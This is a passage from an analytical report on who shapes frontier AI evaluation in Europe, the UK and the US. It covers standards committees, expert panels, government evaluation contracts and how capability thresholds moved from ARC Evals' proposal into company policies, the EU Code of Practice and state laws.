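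To speed up delayed standards, CEN and CENELEC turned to small drafting groups of experts who were already active, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). This favours those who had the resources to attend from the beginning, much as Büthe and Mattli's theory of committees predicts, and newcomers may now find it harder to catch up.

### The international committee and a fight over quality management

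JTC 21 rarely writes standards from scratch. It has to consider adopting those of its international counterpart, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the AI subcommittee of ISO and the IEC. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported that CEN and CENELEC had published 11 documents on AI by June 2025, most of them taken from ISO/IEC.

Companies appear to be stronger in SC 42 than in JTC 21, though the evidence is thin. Corporate Europe Observatory found in 2024 that a vice president of Huawei's research arm chaired SC 42, and that employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and Nvidia convened working groups. Six of seven ISO/IEC standards with a named editor had an editor from a company. European civil society groups with a right to attend JTC 21 have no automatic right to attend SC 42, and would need roughly twice the resources to follow both.

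The two committees also write different kinds of rules. In Europe, a company can gain the presumption of conformity only by meeting requirements, while an ISO/IEC standard can consist largely of recommendations. One expert who sat on both committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that so many SC 42 texts made only recommendations because of lobbying by technology companies.

A dispute over quality management tested how much influence the companies' numbers gave them. SC 42 had already produced a management standard, ISO/IEC 42001, with a Microsoft employee as editor. According to the same expert, American technology companies pushed for JTC 21 to adopt it for the AI Act. Other members objected that the standard concerned an organisation's processes, while the Act regulates products. They also objected to its notion of risk, which would have let a company weigh harm to people's rights against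 its own profits and opportunities.

The companies didn't get what they had asked for. JTC 21 agreed to write a new standard, EN 18286, and compare it with the old one line by line. The Commission separately ruled that ISO/IEC 42001 was unsuitable because its concept of risk and its overall aim differed from the Act's. Companies and consultancies probably made up most of the committee, but the Commission, which has no vote there, could deny the standard legal effect.

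The companies may still have got many of the details they wanted. The Microsoft employee who had edited ISO/IEC 42001 also edited the European project, and members agreed to keep the international wording where they could. ANEC, which also took part from the beginning according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), pressed for stronger consumer protection. A clause that appears in both standards doesn't prove that the companies got it included, because the European bodies have agreed to prioritize international standards that suit European needs.

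The argument also delayed work on quality management by more than a year. Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected large companies of deliberately slowing JTC 21 to keep standard-setting at the international level. The interviewees may be right, but Corporate Europe Observatory reports no document or admission that supports them. The members who refused ISO/IEC 42001 also prolonged the dispute, with good reason.

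### Panels whose members the government chooses

Expert panels work differently, because a public authority selects the members and can exclude people with a conflict of interest. The European Commission announced the members of the AI Act's Scientific Panel on 1 June 2026 in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The panel's 60 experts advise on general-purpose models, including how to evaluate them, so its work is closer to frontier AI testing than JTC 21's. The panel can also alert the EU's AI Office to systemic risks.

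Members of the European Commission's expert panel on AI serve for 24 months in a personal capacity. They may not work for an AI model provider or have a contract with one during their term, and they must publish their interests, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*. Corporate Europe Observatory had asked for similar rules in JTC 21. The Commission refused because a ban on conflicts of interest would shut out AI providers and their technical knowledge.

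These entry rules give the panel almost the opposite membership to a standards committee. The European Commission states that most of the 60 members work in academia. The others work in organisations linked to the public sector, in independent research or in civil society. No panel member works for a frontier developer.

Some universities are particularly well represented. According to the University of Cambridge, three members, including the chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, belong to one Cambridge research centre, and two others used to. Another two work at one institute in Tübingen, according to ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *PIs Sahar & Maksym join EU AI Act* (2026).

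Non-profit evaluators and policy institutes have fewer seats, but many for their size. The members include Marius Hobbhahn, who co-founded Apollo Research; Adam Gleave, who co-founded FAR.AI; Hjalmar Wijk, who has worked at METR; Markus Anderljung, who has worked at GovAI; and Mantas Mazeika, from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit. These five alone make up 8% of the panel, although their field consists of a few small organisations and European universities employ thousands of AI researchers.

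Strictly speaking, none of these people represents an employer, but their employers still see a benefit. When CAIS (2026) announced Mazeika's appointment, it wrote that the panel's mandate "sits squarely within" CAIS's objective of bringing safety research into governance. A member who takes instructions from no one can still influence evaluation methods by knowing one approach better than others.

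The panel has had little time to affect anything. Its special meeting on 9 October 2026 dealt with incidents in which people lost control of AI models, and with how well humans can monitor models.

Industry representatives sit on a separate body, the Advisory Forum. Its 174 members come from companies, universities and civil society, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission sets up independent experts to support application of EU rules* (2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the forum elected one co-chair for commercial interests and one for non-commercial interests. The EU thus consults companies through the forum but keeps them off the panel that deals with the most technical questions about frontier models.

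The United States took a more open approach. In February 2024 the government launched an AI safety consortium around the new institute at NIST, with more than 200 member organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Carnegie Mellon, RAND and METR. Members signed a research agreement with NIST and could join working groups on topics such as capability evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses.

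Membership in a consortium that includes almost everyone is very weak evidence of influence. It can't explain why one member's method became official guidance and another's didn't. A place on the 60-member panel is more informative, because the Commission turned down other candidates. Even so, it may only mean that officials already respected the person's work.

### Paul Christiano's career

People also carry ideas from one employer to the next. Paul Christiano, an American AI researcher, has worked for a frontier developer, a non-profit and a government institute. He led OpenAI's work on aligning language models until 2021 and then founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC). An ARC team developed tests for dangerous capabilities in AI models and became METR in December 2023. Christiano also joined the advisory board of the British government's Frontier AI Taskforce in 2023.

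In April 2024 the US Commerce Department named Christiano head of AI safety at its new institute. Before the appointment, Sharon Goldman of VentureBeat, citing at least two anonymous sources, reported that some NIST staff had threatened to resign over it. They feared that his ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good and has put a lot of money and effort into work on AI risk, would harm the institute's objectivity. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists defended his qualifications for part of the job.

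Christiano returned to ARC as its executive director in August 2026. A month later he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI. He was still a senior technical adviser at NIST, so the announcement said he would stay out of NIST's work on OpenAI and on model evaluations.

Christiano's appointment is good evidence that an evaluator's outlook could have reached a government institute. In April 2023, a year before he took the job, he told The Economist that ARC was considering an industry standard for AI safety. In his new role, he could help write official standards. It is unclear from his appointment whether the institute then tested models differently. It may have hired him because it had already decided to test for dangerous capabilities and he was one of the few people who knew how.

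The usual comparisons don't help much here. The American institute was only five months old when Christiano joined, so it had hardly any earlier practice to compare with. Its British counterpart isn't a clean control either, because he had advised the taskforce that it grew from. Internal drafts would be better evidence.

It is also unclear which organisation's influence Christiano would represent. A researcher could count his time at NIST as a tie between NIST and METR, because METR grew out of his organisation, or between NIST and OpenAI, where he had learned much of what he knew about language models. He was also one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company. Counting every former employer would give non-profits and companies the same tie through the same person, so the count would not show which of them had more influence.

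### The complaint that everyone knows everyone

By September 2026, companies and officials were arguing about who should be the trusted outside evaluators of frontier AI. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives considered the existing safety groups too close to the leading AI companies. Critics also singled out people at METR and elsewhere for their links to effective altruism.

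METR had recently investigated an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One of the lead outside investigators is married to Christiano, who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board that month. METR's spokesperson said he joined only after the investigation ended. METR has also said it takes no funding from frontier developers. Curi also noted that an Anthropic employee had recently left to work at METR.

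The critics accuse evaluators of being too friendly with developers and of sharing a movement's fear of advanced AI, which would have different effects. Friendship with developers should make evaluators lenient, while fear of advanced AI should make them harsh, or at least lead them to look for catastrophic risks and neglect others. Both accusations could be true of the same organisation, which might choose its tests according to its own fears and then describe the results gently. Knowing only that an evaluator has ties to both developers and the movement is therefore not enough to predict which way its findings will lean.

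The critics also have interests. An AI executive may prefer an evaluator who knows less about where to look, and the White House favoured letting the industry police itself. The ties they point to are nonetheless on record.

AI companies and safety officials reply that AI research has always been a small, close-knit field and that people from frontier developers are well suited to judge what models can do. This is a good argument, because an evaluator who has never trained a large model may not know how to draw out its best performance, and would then report that the model is safer than it is. A ban on former employees would exclude many of the people best able to avoid that mistake.

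The reply explains how the ties arise better than it deals with their effects. Friends in a small field could still be honest, or they could be biased. Shared blind spots are also a concern, because people who trained in the same few places may leave out the same risks even if nobody does anyone a favour. Evaluators could test for this by giving the same model to two teams, one with former developer staff and one without, and comparing the questions they ask and the answers they get. The choice of questions would be more informative, because a difference in the answers might reflect skill.

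Bringing in other evaluators would replace these ties with different ones. Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor, already evaluates AI systems for its clients. Its head of AI, Eric Syphard, told Curi that many existing evaluations focus on performance and omit issues such as how often a model creates software vulnerabilities. Such a contractor may have weaker ties to the AI safety community, but it depends on paying clients.

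## What government contracts pay research institutions to decide

Evaluators' clients include governments, and a government contract can let an evaluator decide more than a committee seat does. A contractor writes the first version of a text alone or with a few officials, instead of arguing over a shared text as committee members do. Procurement notices are also more informative than committee membership lists because they usually give the task, the price and the winner.

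### The EU's six lots

The AI Act lets the EU's AI Office monitor developers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself. The Commission can then ask a developer to reduce a risk or restrict a model's availability. In 2025 the office looked for contractors to help. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* put the budget at €9,080,000. The money comes from the EU's Digital Europe Programme, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring*, and bidders had until 25 August 2025 to apply.

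The European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, divides the work into six lots. Five each cover one kind of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over AI; harmful manipulation; and "sociotechnical" risks, such as damage to democratic processes. The sixth covers software and methods for testing AI agents on any of these risks.

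Contractors on the five risk lots have similar tasks, though the amount of each task varies by lot. The table illustrates these tasks with the example of an amateur who wants to grow a dangerous virus.

| What the contractor delivers | Choices it can settle in the virus example |
|---|---|
| Risk model and scenarios, from workshops with the AI Office | Which virus, what sort of amateur, and which step of the work to test |
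| Thresholds | How large a gain makes the model too dangerous |
| New test tools, private to the Commission | The harmless stand-in task, the questions and the scoring |
| Existing public tests, fitted to the risk model | Which earlier tests count, and as evidence of what |
| Reference procedure for assessing risk | Number of attempts, web access, refusals on or off, comparison group |
| Reporting template | Which results officials see, and how much uncertainty |
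| Red-teaming and uplift studies on request | How testers carry out the most expensive tests |
| Regular briefings on new models, incidents and methods | Which problems officials hear about first |

Together these cover almost every choice involved in specifying an evaluation. The AI Office takes part in the workshops and can reject what it receives, so the contractor doesn't make all of these choices alone. But the Commission is paying the contractor to write the first draft of each item.

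### How a risk model produces a threshold

The risk model is probably the most important item, because the threshold depends on assumptions that no test of an AI model can check. Suppose *N* amateurs try to make a biological weapon each year, and an AI model raises each one's chance of success by Δ*p*. The AI model then causes an average of *N* × Δ*p* extra attacks a year. If officials will tolerate at most *L* extra attacks a year, the largest acceptable Δ*p* is *L*/*N*.

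Say officials choose *L* = 0.01, or one extra attack per century. (All numbers here are invented.) A contractor who assumes 10 attempts a year gets a limit of 0.1 percentage points, and one who assumes 50 gets 0.02 points.

Testers can't measure success at the real task, so the contractor also has to say how the stand-in task relates to it. If one in 100 amateurs who can finish the stand-in could also finish the real task, the two limits become gains of 10 points and 2 points on the test. A study with 20 people in each group, like the one in the virus example, has a standard error of about 15 points, which is too large to distinguish either gain from no gain. The contractor would therefore also have to decide how many volunteers are enough.

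Officials can reasonably insist on choosing *L*, because the choice is a political judgement about acceptable risk. The number of attempts changes the threshold fivefold here, even though it looks like a technical detail. Jasanoff's point about who gets to call a question "science" applies, since a contractor could settle much of the policy while filling in the technical part.

### Who won the lots

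FAR.AI leads the CBRN lot. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) names SecureBio and SaferAI as its partners. GovAI is a subcontractor for modelling threats, along with two smaller firms, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp. The work lasts three years.

Technopolis Group, a research consultancy, won the sociotechnical lot. Its collaborators include TNO, a Dutch applied research organisation; Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit; and the consultancy WIK-Consult. Its work runs from January 2026 to the end of 2028.

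The other winners are harder to establish. *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that Capgemini, a French consultancy and IT company, will lead an EU consortium on AI safety and cyber risk. This may be the tender's cyber lot, but the news came in November, about nine months after FAR.AI's, so it may be a separate contract.

| Lot | Budget | Known contractors |
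|---|---|---|
| CBRN | €1.8 million | FAR.AI (leader), SecureBio, SaferAI; subcontractors GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp |
| Cyber offence | €2 million | Possibly Capgemini (leader) |
| Loss of control | €1.8 million | Unknown |
| Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million | Leader unknown; FAR.AI is a subcontractor for red-teaming |
| Sociotechnical | €1.2 million | Technopolis (leader), TNO, Algorithm Audit, WIK-Consult, Spark, and academics from Leiden and Oxford |
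| Agent-testing software | €1.08 million | Unknown |

Non-profit evaluators don't clearly dominate the tender. If Capgemini has the cyber lot, consultancies lead €3.2 million of the work and a non-profit leads €1.8 million. Either group could have the larger share overall, depending on who leads the remaining €4.08 million, or 45% of the total.

Universities have little visible role in these contracts. Technopolis mentions academic experts from Leiden and Oxford, but no university leads any of the lots whose leader is known. One likely reason is that academics need to publish, while the Commission wants to keep the new tests to itself. Bidding also takes administrative work that is routine for consultancies but not for research groups.

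The known contractors include companies, which are consultancies and engineering firms. None is a frontier developer, which would be setting thresholds for its own products. Developers are also less able to obstruct this work than most outside testing, because Article 92 lets the Commission request access to a model for its own evaluation and appoint independent experts to carry it out.

The fees are small for organisations of this kind. Split equally among six organisations over three years, the CBRN budget comes to €100,000 a year for each. An organisation that bids for such work may want the role more than the money, though a small non-profit could need both.

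### A supplier to two governments

SecureBio's part of the CBRN lot shows how a contractor can bring its own methods into official use. SecureBio (2026) says it will fit established tests into the Commission's framework, and gives as an example its own Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. It will also write new tests where there are gaps, compare models' scores with those of human experts, and check the quality of the evaluations.

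An organisation that selects existing tests has a reason to favour the one it wrote, because it knows that test best and gains from its use. The test might also be the best available. A researcher could check which rival tests SecureBio considered, and whether anyone outside the consortium compared them.

SecureBio describes the European work as its second major government contract for biological evaluations, after one from CAISI, the American institute. It doesn't give the value or date of the American contract. That contract may have helped SecureBio win the European one, or both governments may simply have wanted the same skills.

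Two governments that hire the same specialist may end up with similar tests even if neither adopts the other's standard. Results would then be easier to compare across the Atlantic, but both governments could miss a danger that SecureBio overlooked.

### What the Commission can decide without its contractors

The AI Office has its own expertise. According to the European Commission's *New paper in Science* (2026), staff from the office and the Joint Research Centre helped write a paper on how evaluations can provide meaningful information about risk without being too burdensome. Officials who publish on how much testing is enough can probably challenge a contractor's threshold. If Haas is right that experts gain influence when officials are uncertain, contractors should have less influence over the AI Office.

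The Commission had also chosen the five risks before anyone submitted a bid. It gave sociotechnical risks €1.2 million of the €8 million for the five risk lots, or 15%, and the rest to weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and manipulation. Neither FAR.AI nor Technopolis could have used its contract to set those proportions, but they might have influenced them earlier. Technopolis had already helped the AI Office prepare the Code of Practice, and presents the new project as building on that work.

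It is too early to say how much the contractors' work matters in enforcement. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Officials can request information without a test or a threshold, but they would need both to argue that a model is too dangerous to remain available.

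FAR.AI's co-founder Adam Gleave also sits on the AI Act's Scientific Panel. FAR.AI could therefore help define a threshold under contract while Gleave advises, in a personal capacity, on whether a model is dangerous. Officials could reduce this overlap by having other panel members review the CBRN work.

### British contracts with and without competition

The UK government bought its evaluation work in separate contracts, mostly through the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which housed UK AISI until July 2026. The table lists six of these contracts.

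| Supplier and date | Task | Value | Tenders received |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse, January 2024 | Biology tests for models that can use tools | £235,084 | 1 |
| Smarter Society, October 2024 | Administering a fund for outside evaluations | £2.3 million | Not stated |
| Faculty Science, November 2024 | Mapping attacks on AI systems and their safeguards | £298,000 to £900,000 | Not stated |
| Mila, May 2025 | Delivering the *International AI Safety Report* | £720,000 | Direct award |
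| Rethink Priorities UK, July 2025 | Research and tests on cyber and autonomous capabilities | £5 million | 18 |
| SaferAI, October 2025 | Reviewing UK AISI's risk assessment methods | £63,542.92 | 1 |

The SaferAI contract is the smallest, but its task is unusual. SaferAI, a French non-profit with an interest in how everyone manages AI risk, was hired to assess how a government institute, UK AISI, manages it. UK AISI was free to ignore the advice. But reviewing a method requires saying what a good one looks like, and SaferAI could say this directly to the institute's own staff.

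DSIT's *Justification* (2025) is the award notice. The only reason officials gave in it for skipping a competition was an "absence of competition for technical reason". They recorded one tender, but also a lowest offer of £63,542.92 and a highest of £64,000, so some details on the form may be wrong.

More than one organisation could probably have reviewed the institute's methods. Engineers and academics have assessed risks in nuclear power and aviation for decades, and some of them could have done it. DSIT may have wanted reviewers who already understood AI models, which would leave far fewer candidates. But people from outside AI might have noticed weaknesses that AI specialists share.

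The case for a direct award was stronger for FutureHouse, a San Francisco non-profit that builds AI for biological research. DSIT signed the contract in January 2024, about two months after the institute was founded, and stated that only FutureHouse could supply the tests (DSIT, 2024). Few organisations then worked on AI models that used biological software, and the new institute needed tests quickly.

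Rethink Priorities, a research non-profit with roots in effective altruism, had to compete for a DSIT contract. DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025) weights bids 70% on quality, 20% on price and 10% on social value. Eighteen organisations bid, 13 of them small or medium-sized. The contract was listed at £5 million when awarded, double the initial estimate.

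Officials classed the Rethink Priorities contract as an award "without prior publication of a call for competition", the heading they also used for SaferAI and FutureHouse. But they had invited bids for it through a list of pre-approved suppliers, so they didn't need to publish a new call. Anyone who counts closed awards from the official forms would wrongly include this contract, which accounts for 83% of the total value of the four contracts in the table whose procedure is clear.

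The 17 losing bidders would make a good comparison group. If their later proposals to UK AISI did about as well as those from Rethink Priorities, the contract probably gave it little extra influence. The notice identifies only the winner, so a researcher would have to get the other names from DSIT or ask likely bidders.

### Who writes the questions

Some British contracts directly gave suppliers the job of specifying evaluations. In DSIT's *Accessible Cyber Attacks Evaluations and Research*, officials asked the supplier to design sets of questions for priority capabilities and to justify them as robust tests. The supplier would also comment on other evaluations that DSIT produced.

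Other contracts left fewer decisions to the supplier. For a £43,462.44 study of persuasion, AISI (2024) had already decided to examine AI systems that behave like humans, using models prompted to seem as human as possible. The supplier could still influence how the study measured people's reactions.

UK AISI gave one of the more influential roles to a company. It chose Faculty Science, a London AI firm, to survey how attackers might get around the safeguards of closed AI systems. According to the notice (AISI, 2024), the purpose is to develop risk assessments. AISI expected the winner to be a "significant strategic collaborator" of its safeguards team and to supply key information for its models of system security. FAR.AI holds much the same position in the CBRN lot, so governments don't reserve such work for non-profits.

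The largest number of tests may have come through an intermediary. UK AISI wanted to "massively increase" its collection of tests, and DSIT paid the company Smarter Society £2.3 million to administer a fund for outside evaluations (DSIT, 2025). The contract ran from October 2024 to March 2025, but the notice is dated October 2025. It names the administrator but none of the evaluators the fund paid, so a count based on procurement notices would miss the organisations that wrote those tests.

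### A contract that followed an appointment

The *International AI Safety Report* summarises for governments what researchers know about AI risks and how well current tests work. It sets no rules, but policymakers can use it when they decide what to require. UK AISI provides its secretariat. In 2025 the institute needed an organisation to hire and pay the specialists, editors and designers for the second edition.

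DSIT gave the work without a competition to Mila, a Quebec AI institute with close links to universities in Montreal. According to its *International Resource* (2025), DSIT chose Mila because the institute's founder, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, chairs the report. British ministers had appointed him directly, and as chair he determines the report's final scope, selects the writing group and the senior advisers, and manages the drafting. DSIT argued that the writers had to be accountable to him, and that only employing them through his own institute would ensure this. The award, which DSIT confirmed in May 2025, was worth £720,000.

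The £720,000 contract is therefore weak evidence that procurement gave Mila influence. Ministers gave Bengio his authority over the text, and he would have had it even if another organisation had paid the writers. A researcher who measured influence by counting contracts would include this one but overlook the appointment that led to it.

This case is better evidence about universities. Bengio is an academic, and DSIT praised Mila for its concentration of academic researchers in deep learning, the method behind most current AI. Academics may do poorly in tenders for private tests but much better when a government wants a public review of the science, where reputation and publications are an advantage.

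### RAND and NIST in 2023

American politicians were already arguing about such awards in 2023. On 30 October, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that gave NIST new testing work and required developers of the most powerful models to report to the government. In December, Politico reported that RAND had played a substantial part in drafting the order, including the reporting requirements. RAND had received more than $15 million that year from Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close links to effective altruism, for work on AI and biological risks. Press reports named RAND as a planned research partner of NIST's new AI Safety Institute.

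Three Democratic and three Republican leaders of the House science committee wrote to NIST's director on 14 December. According to *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023), from Valerie Foushee's office, they complained that findings in AI safety research were "often self-referential" and lacked the quality that comes from revision after expert criticism. They also noted disagreement in the field over its scope and definitions.

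The letter didn't name a recipient, though a footnote cited a RAND study. Its signatories worried that awards might fund research that failed to reduce risks, relied on invalid evaluation methods or was hidden by corporate secrecy, according to Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST's new AI grant funding*. They asked NIST to brief their staff on how it would choose recipients and use the money.

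NIST told reporters that it was considering a competitive process and had not made a decision. RAND defended its advice on the order as part of its normal work for policymakers. It is unclear what happened to the planned award. RAND joined NIST's consortium in February 2024, and Carnegie Mellon received its award for AI testing later that year. The Carnegie Mellon award would have suited the people who wrote the letter, but there is no evidence that they caused it.

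Data & Society, a New York research institute that studies technology's social effects, cited the letter in its *Response to RFI Related to NIST's Assignments Under the AI Executive Order* (February 2024). The institute argued that NIST should involve civil society and the communities that technology has harmed, while the members of Congress had asked mainly for scientific quality and transparency. A closed award to a well-connected institute would fail both standards, but a competition judged only on scientific merit might still leave out civil society and the harmed communities.

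If Politico's account is right, RAND had its greatest influence while officials were writing the 2023 executive order on AI, before any NIST award. Its influence on the law was brief, because President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### Scarce skills and shared assumptions

The best argument for these contracts is that governments can't easily hire the people they need. Someone who designs a biological test for AI has to know both virology and how to get the best performance from a model, and few people do. A contract gives a government access to such a person for a few months or years without having to match a technology company's salary.

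Contracts can also be fast, at least when officials skip the competition. DSIT published its intention to hire Mila on 23 April 2025 and decided the award 26 days later. In the EU tender, more than five months passed between the deadline for bids and FAR.AI's announcement. A government facing a new model every few months might prefer the faster timetable, but the House members warned that good evaluation suites could take years to develop and that NIST shouldn't rush.

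The British record gives some support to the complaint about contracts awarded without open competition, but the sums were mostly small. The worry that one school of thought wins the work is more serious, because competition doesn't necessarily prevent it. FAR.AI, SecureBio and GovAI, which focus on severe risks from advanced AI, have all received grants from Open Philanthropy, as RAND did. FAR.AI's team won an open tender, and Rethink Priorities beat 17 other bidders. If few people outside this community have built tests for these risks, officials who reward experience will keep choosing its members.

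Their shared outlook matters more for the risk model than for writing good virology questions, where it may not matter much. To build the risk model, a contractor has to guess how many people would attempt an attack and how capable they are. People who joined the field because they fear catastrophe might guess high, while a consultancy that hopes to work for AI companies might guess low.

Outside scientists would normally catch such errors, but they can't review tests that the Commission keeps private. The Commission has good reason to keep the questions secret, since developers could train their models on published ones and the scores would then mean little. It could still publish the risk model and the calculation behind each threshold without causing this problem, leaving out any parts that describe how to carry out an attack.

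It could also hire a second team with a different background to set a threshold for the same risk without seeing the first team's work. Even repeating the entire CBRN lot would cost about €1.8 million. If the two thresholds differed by a factor of five, officials would know that the choice of contractor affected the result, and could ask each team which assumption caused the difference.

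## How evaluators' proposals entered codes and official guidance

Evaluators and policy institutes publish many of their proposals, so researchers can trace their ideas into later codes, laws and guidance. The idea that can be traced furthest is the capability threshold, a level of ability, set in advance, at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. In the virus example, a company might promise not to release any model that raises amateurs' success by 20 percentage points until the company can reliably block dangerous requests.

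### From a blog post to a summit

ARC Evals, the team that became METR, proposed "responsible scaling policies" in a blog post on 26 September 2023. Under such a policy, a developer states which dangerous capabilities it can handle with its current protections, how it will test for them, and what it will do if a model exceeds that limit. If it can't improve its protections in time, it pauses. ARC Evals also wanted outsiders to be able to check whether the developer kept its promises.

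Anthropic published a policy of this kind a week before ARC Evals published its proposal, but it credited ARC Evals with originating the framework and with advising it on tests of autonomous capabilities. Although a company gains some credibility by thanking an outside evaluator, this credit is still better evidence of influence than anything that came later.

OpenAI followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. All three companies tied safeguards to test results, but each defined its own levels. In May 2023, researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, ARC, GovAI and several universities had already jointly argued that developers should test for dangerous capabilities and use the results to decide on training and release.

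Governments took up thresholds at the Seoul summit in May 2024, where leading developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. In *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, a submission to NIST, Schuett, Williams and colleagues at GovAI counted 13 developers that had promised a policy by February 2025, in addition to those that already had one. The signatories agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and to check how close their models were to those thresholds. They also agreed that, in the extreme, they would not develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds.

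The Seoul commitments kept METR's proposed pause, at least in their wording. But they set thresholds for risk rather than capability, so a company can argue that a very capable model is still low-risk. METR had also demanded outside checks, but companies promised only to explain how outsiders take part in assessing risks.

### From pledges to laws

The EU's Code of Practice returned to defining levels of risk by what a model can do. Under its Safety and Security chapter, developers have to divide each systemic risk into tiers based on capabilities, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. They may add other measures, such as estimates of risk. A developer that judges a risk unacceptable has to reduce it before going ahead. Developers still choose the tiers, but they have to justify them to the AI Office.

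California's SB 53 was meant to carry out the advice of a working group whose leaders came from Stanford, Berkeley and the Carnegie Endowment, a policy institute. Governor Gavin Newsom convened the group after vetoing SB 1047, a bill passed by the state's legislature in 2024 that would have banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. The group reported in June 2025.

The bill did not mention capability thresholds when it reached a state assembly committee that July. The committee added them, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) attributes the change to the working group's report. The thresholds therefore reached the bill through academics, though the group may have learned about them from METR or the companies. Advocacy groups, rather than evaluators, sponsored the bill.

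The same amendments would have required yearly outside audits from 2030. Newsom signed a version in September 2025 that kept the thresholds but did not require audits. The largest developers already had thresholds, so having to publish them probably added little work, whereas audits would have been new.

New York's RAISE Act changed in a similar way. Legislators passed it in June 2025 with a ban on releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after legislators agreed to amend it along the lines of California's law. The amended act replaces the ban with a requirement to publish a framework that includes thresholds. New York therefore took the threshold requirement from California, and only indirectly from METR.

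| Text | What prompts a response | Response |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Evals' proposal, 2023 | A dangerous capability that current protections can't handle | Better protections, or a pause |
| Company policies, 2023–24 | Capability levels or graded categories of risk | More security and safeguards, and limits on release or development |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Severe risks that are intolerable without safeguards | Safeguards or, in the extreme, no development or release |
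| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | Risk tiers, defined mainly by capabilities | Safeguards, and no release while the risk is unacceptable |
| SB 53, 2025 | Capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk | Whatever the developer's published framework promises |
| RAISE Act, as amended | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 |

In every row, the developer chooses what score is too high. No government took over that choice, and in both American states the governor rejected a legal limit on risk. But METR's structure spread widely, and this non-profit evaluator seems to have had real influence on the form of the rules.

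METR's influence after 2023 is harder to judge. Once several large developers had adopted thresholds, lawmakers could copy existing practice without having heard of METR, and companies had little reason to object. METR also continued to help companies write their policies, according to its *Progress Report* (2025), so some of its influence on later laws may have come through the companies.

### Who wrote the Code of Practice

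The EU's AI Office appointed the chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the Code from among independent experts who had expressed interest, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page. They led four working groups with nearly 1,000 participants from companies, civil society, universities and elsewhere. Nine of the chairs and vice-chairs wrote the Safety and Security chapter.

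| Drafter | Working group | Affiliation at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Matthias Samwald, chair | Risk assessment | Medical University of Vienna |
| Marta Ziosi | Risk assessment | University of Oxford |
| Alexander Zacherl | Risk assessment | Independent, formerly at UK AISI |
| Yoshua Bengio, chair | Technical safeguards | University of Montreal and Mila |
| Daniel Privitera | Technical safeguards | KIRA Center, a Berlin non-profit |
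| Nitarshan Rajkumar | Technical safeguards | University of Cambridge |
| Marietje Schaake, chair | Governance | Stanford University |
| Markus Anderljung | Governance | GovAI |
| Anka Reuel | Governance | Stanford University |

Six of the nine worked or studied at universities, and none worked for a frontier developer or a non-profit evaluator. If we classify the nine by employer, academics wrote Europe's rules on evaluating the riskiest models, and this is strong evidence that university groups can have more influence than theories of standard-setting predict.

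However, people's employers may be a poor guide to their outlook. Privitera was a lead writer of the first *International AI Safety Report*, under Bengio. Rajkumar had helped set up UK AISI. Anderljung was one of the GovAI researchers who urged NIST to use capability thresholds in 2024, the year the Code's drafting began. He could have introduced the idea to the drafting, but so could almost anyone else involved, since the largest developers already used such thresholds.

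In each round, the AI Office invited developers to separate workshops with the chairs drafting the code. The first took place on 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft came out. Other participants could speak at working-group meetings or comment in writing. The chairs received 354 written submissions on the first draft, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). The Commission promised to share minutes of the developers' workshops, so other groups could find out afterwards what the companies had said.

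The second draft followed on 19 December, with comments due by 15 January, a schedule that favoured organisations with staff available over Christmas. The chairs did not announce plans for extra workshops for civil society and for companies that build on other firms' models until the third draft, in March 2025. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) lists 16 safety and security commitments in that draft. The final text, published two months late on 10 July, has 10. Some commitments were merged, so the count is a poor measure of how strict the Code became.

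Universities and evaluators had the most say while the experts were drafting the Code, but companies also have a continuing role in applying it. Twenty-one had signed the whole Code, and xAI only the safety chapter, according to *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission's page on the final text. Signatories belong to a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that regularly discusses how to apply the Code consistently.

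### The duty to use outside evaluators

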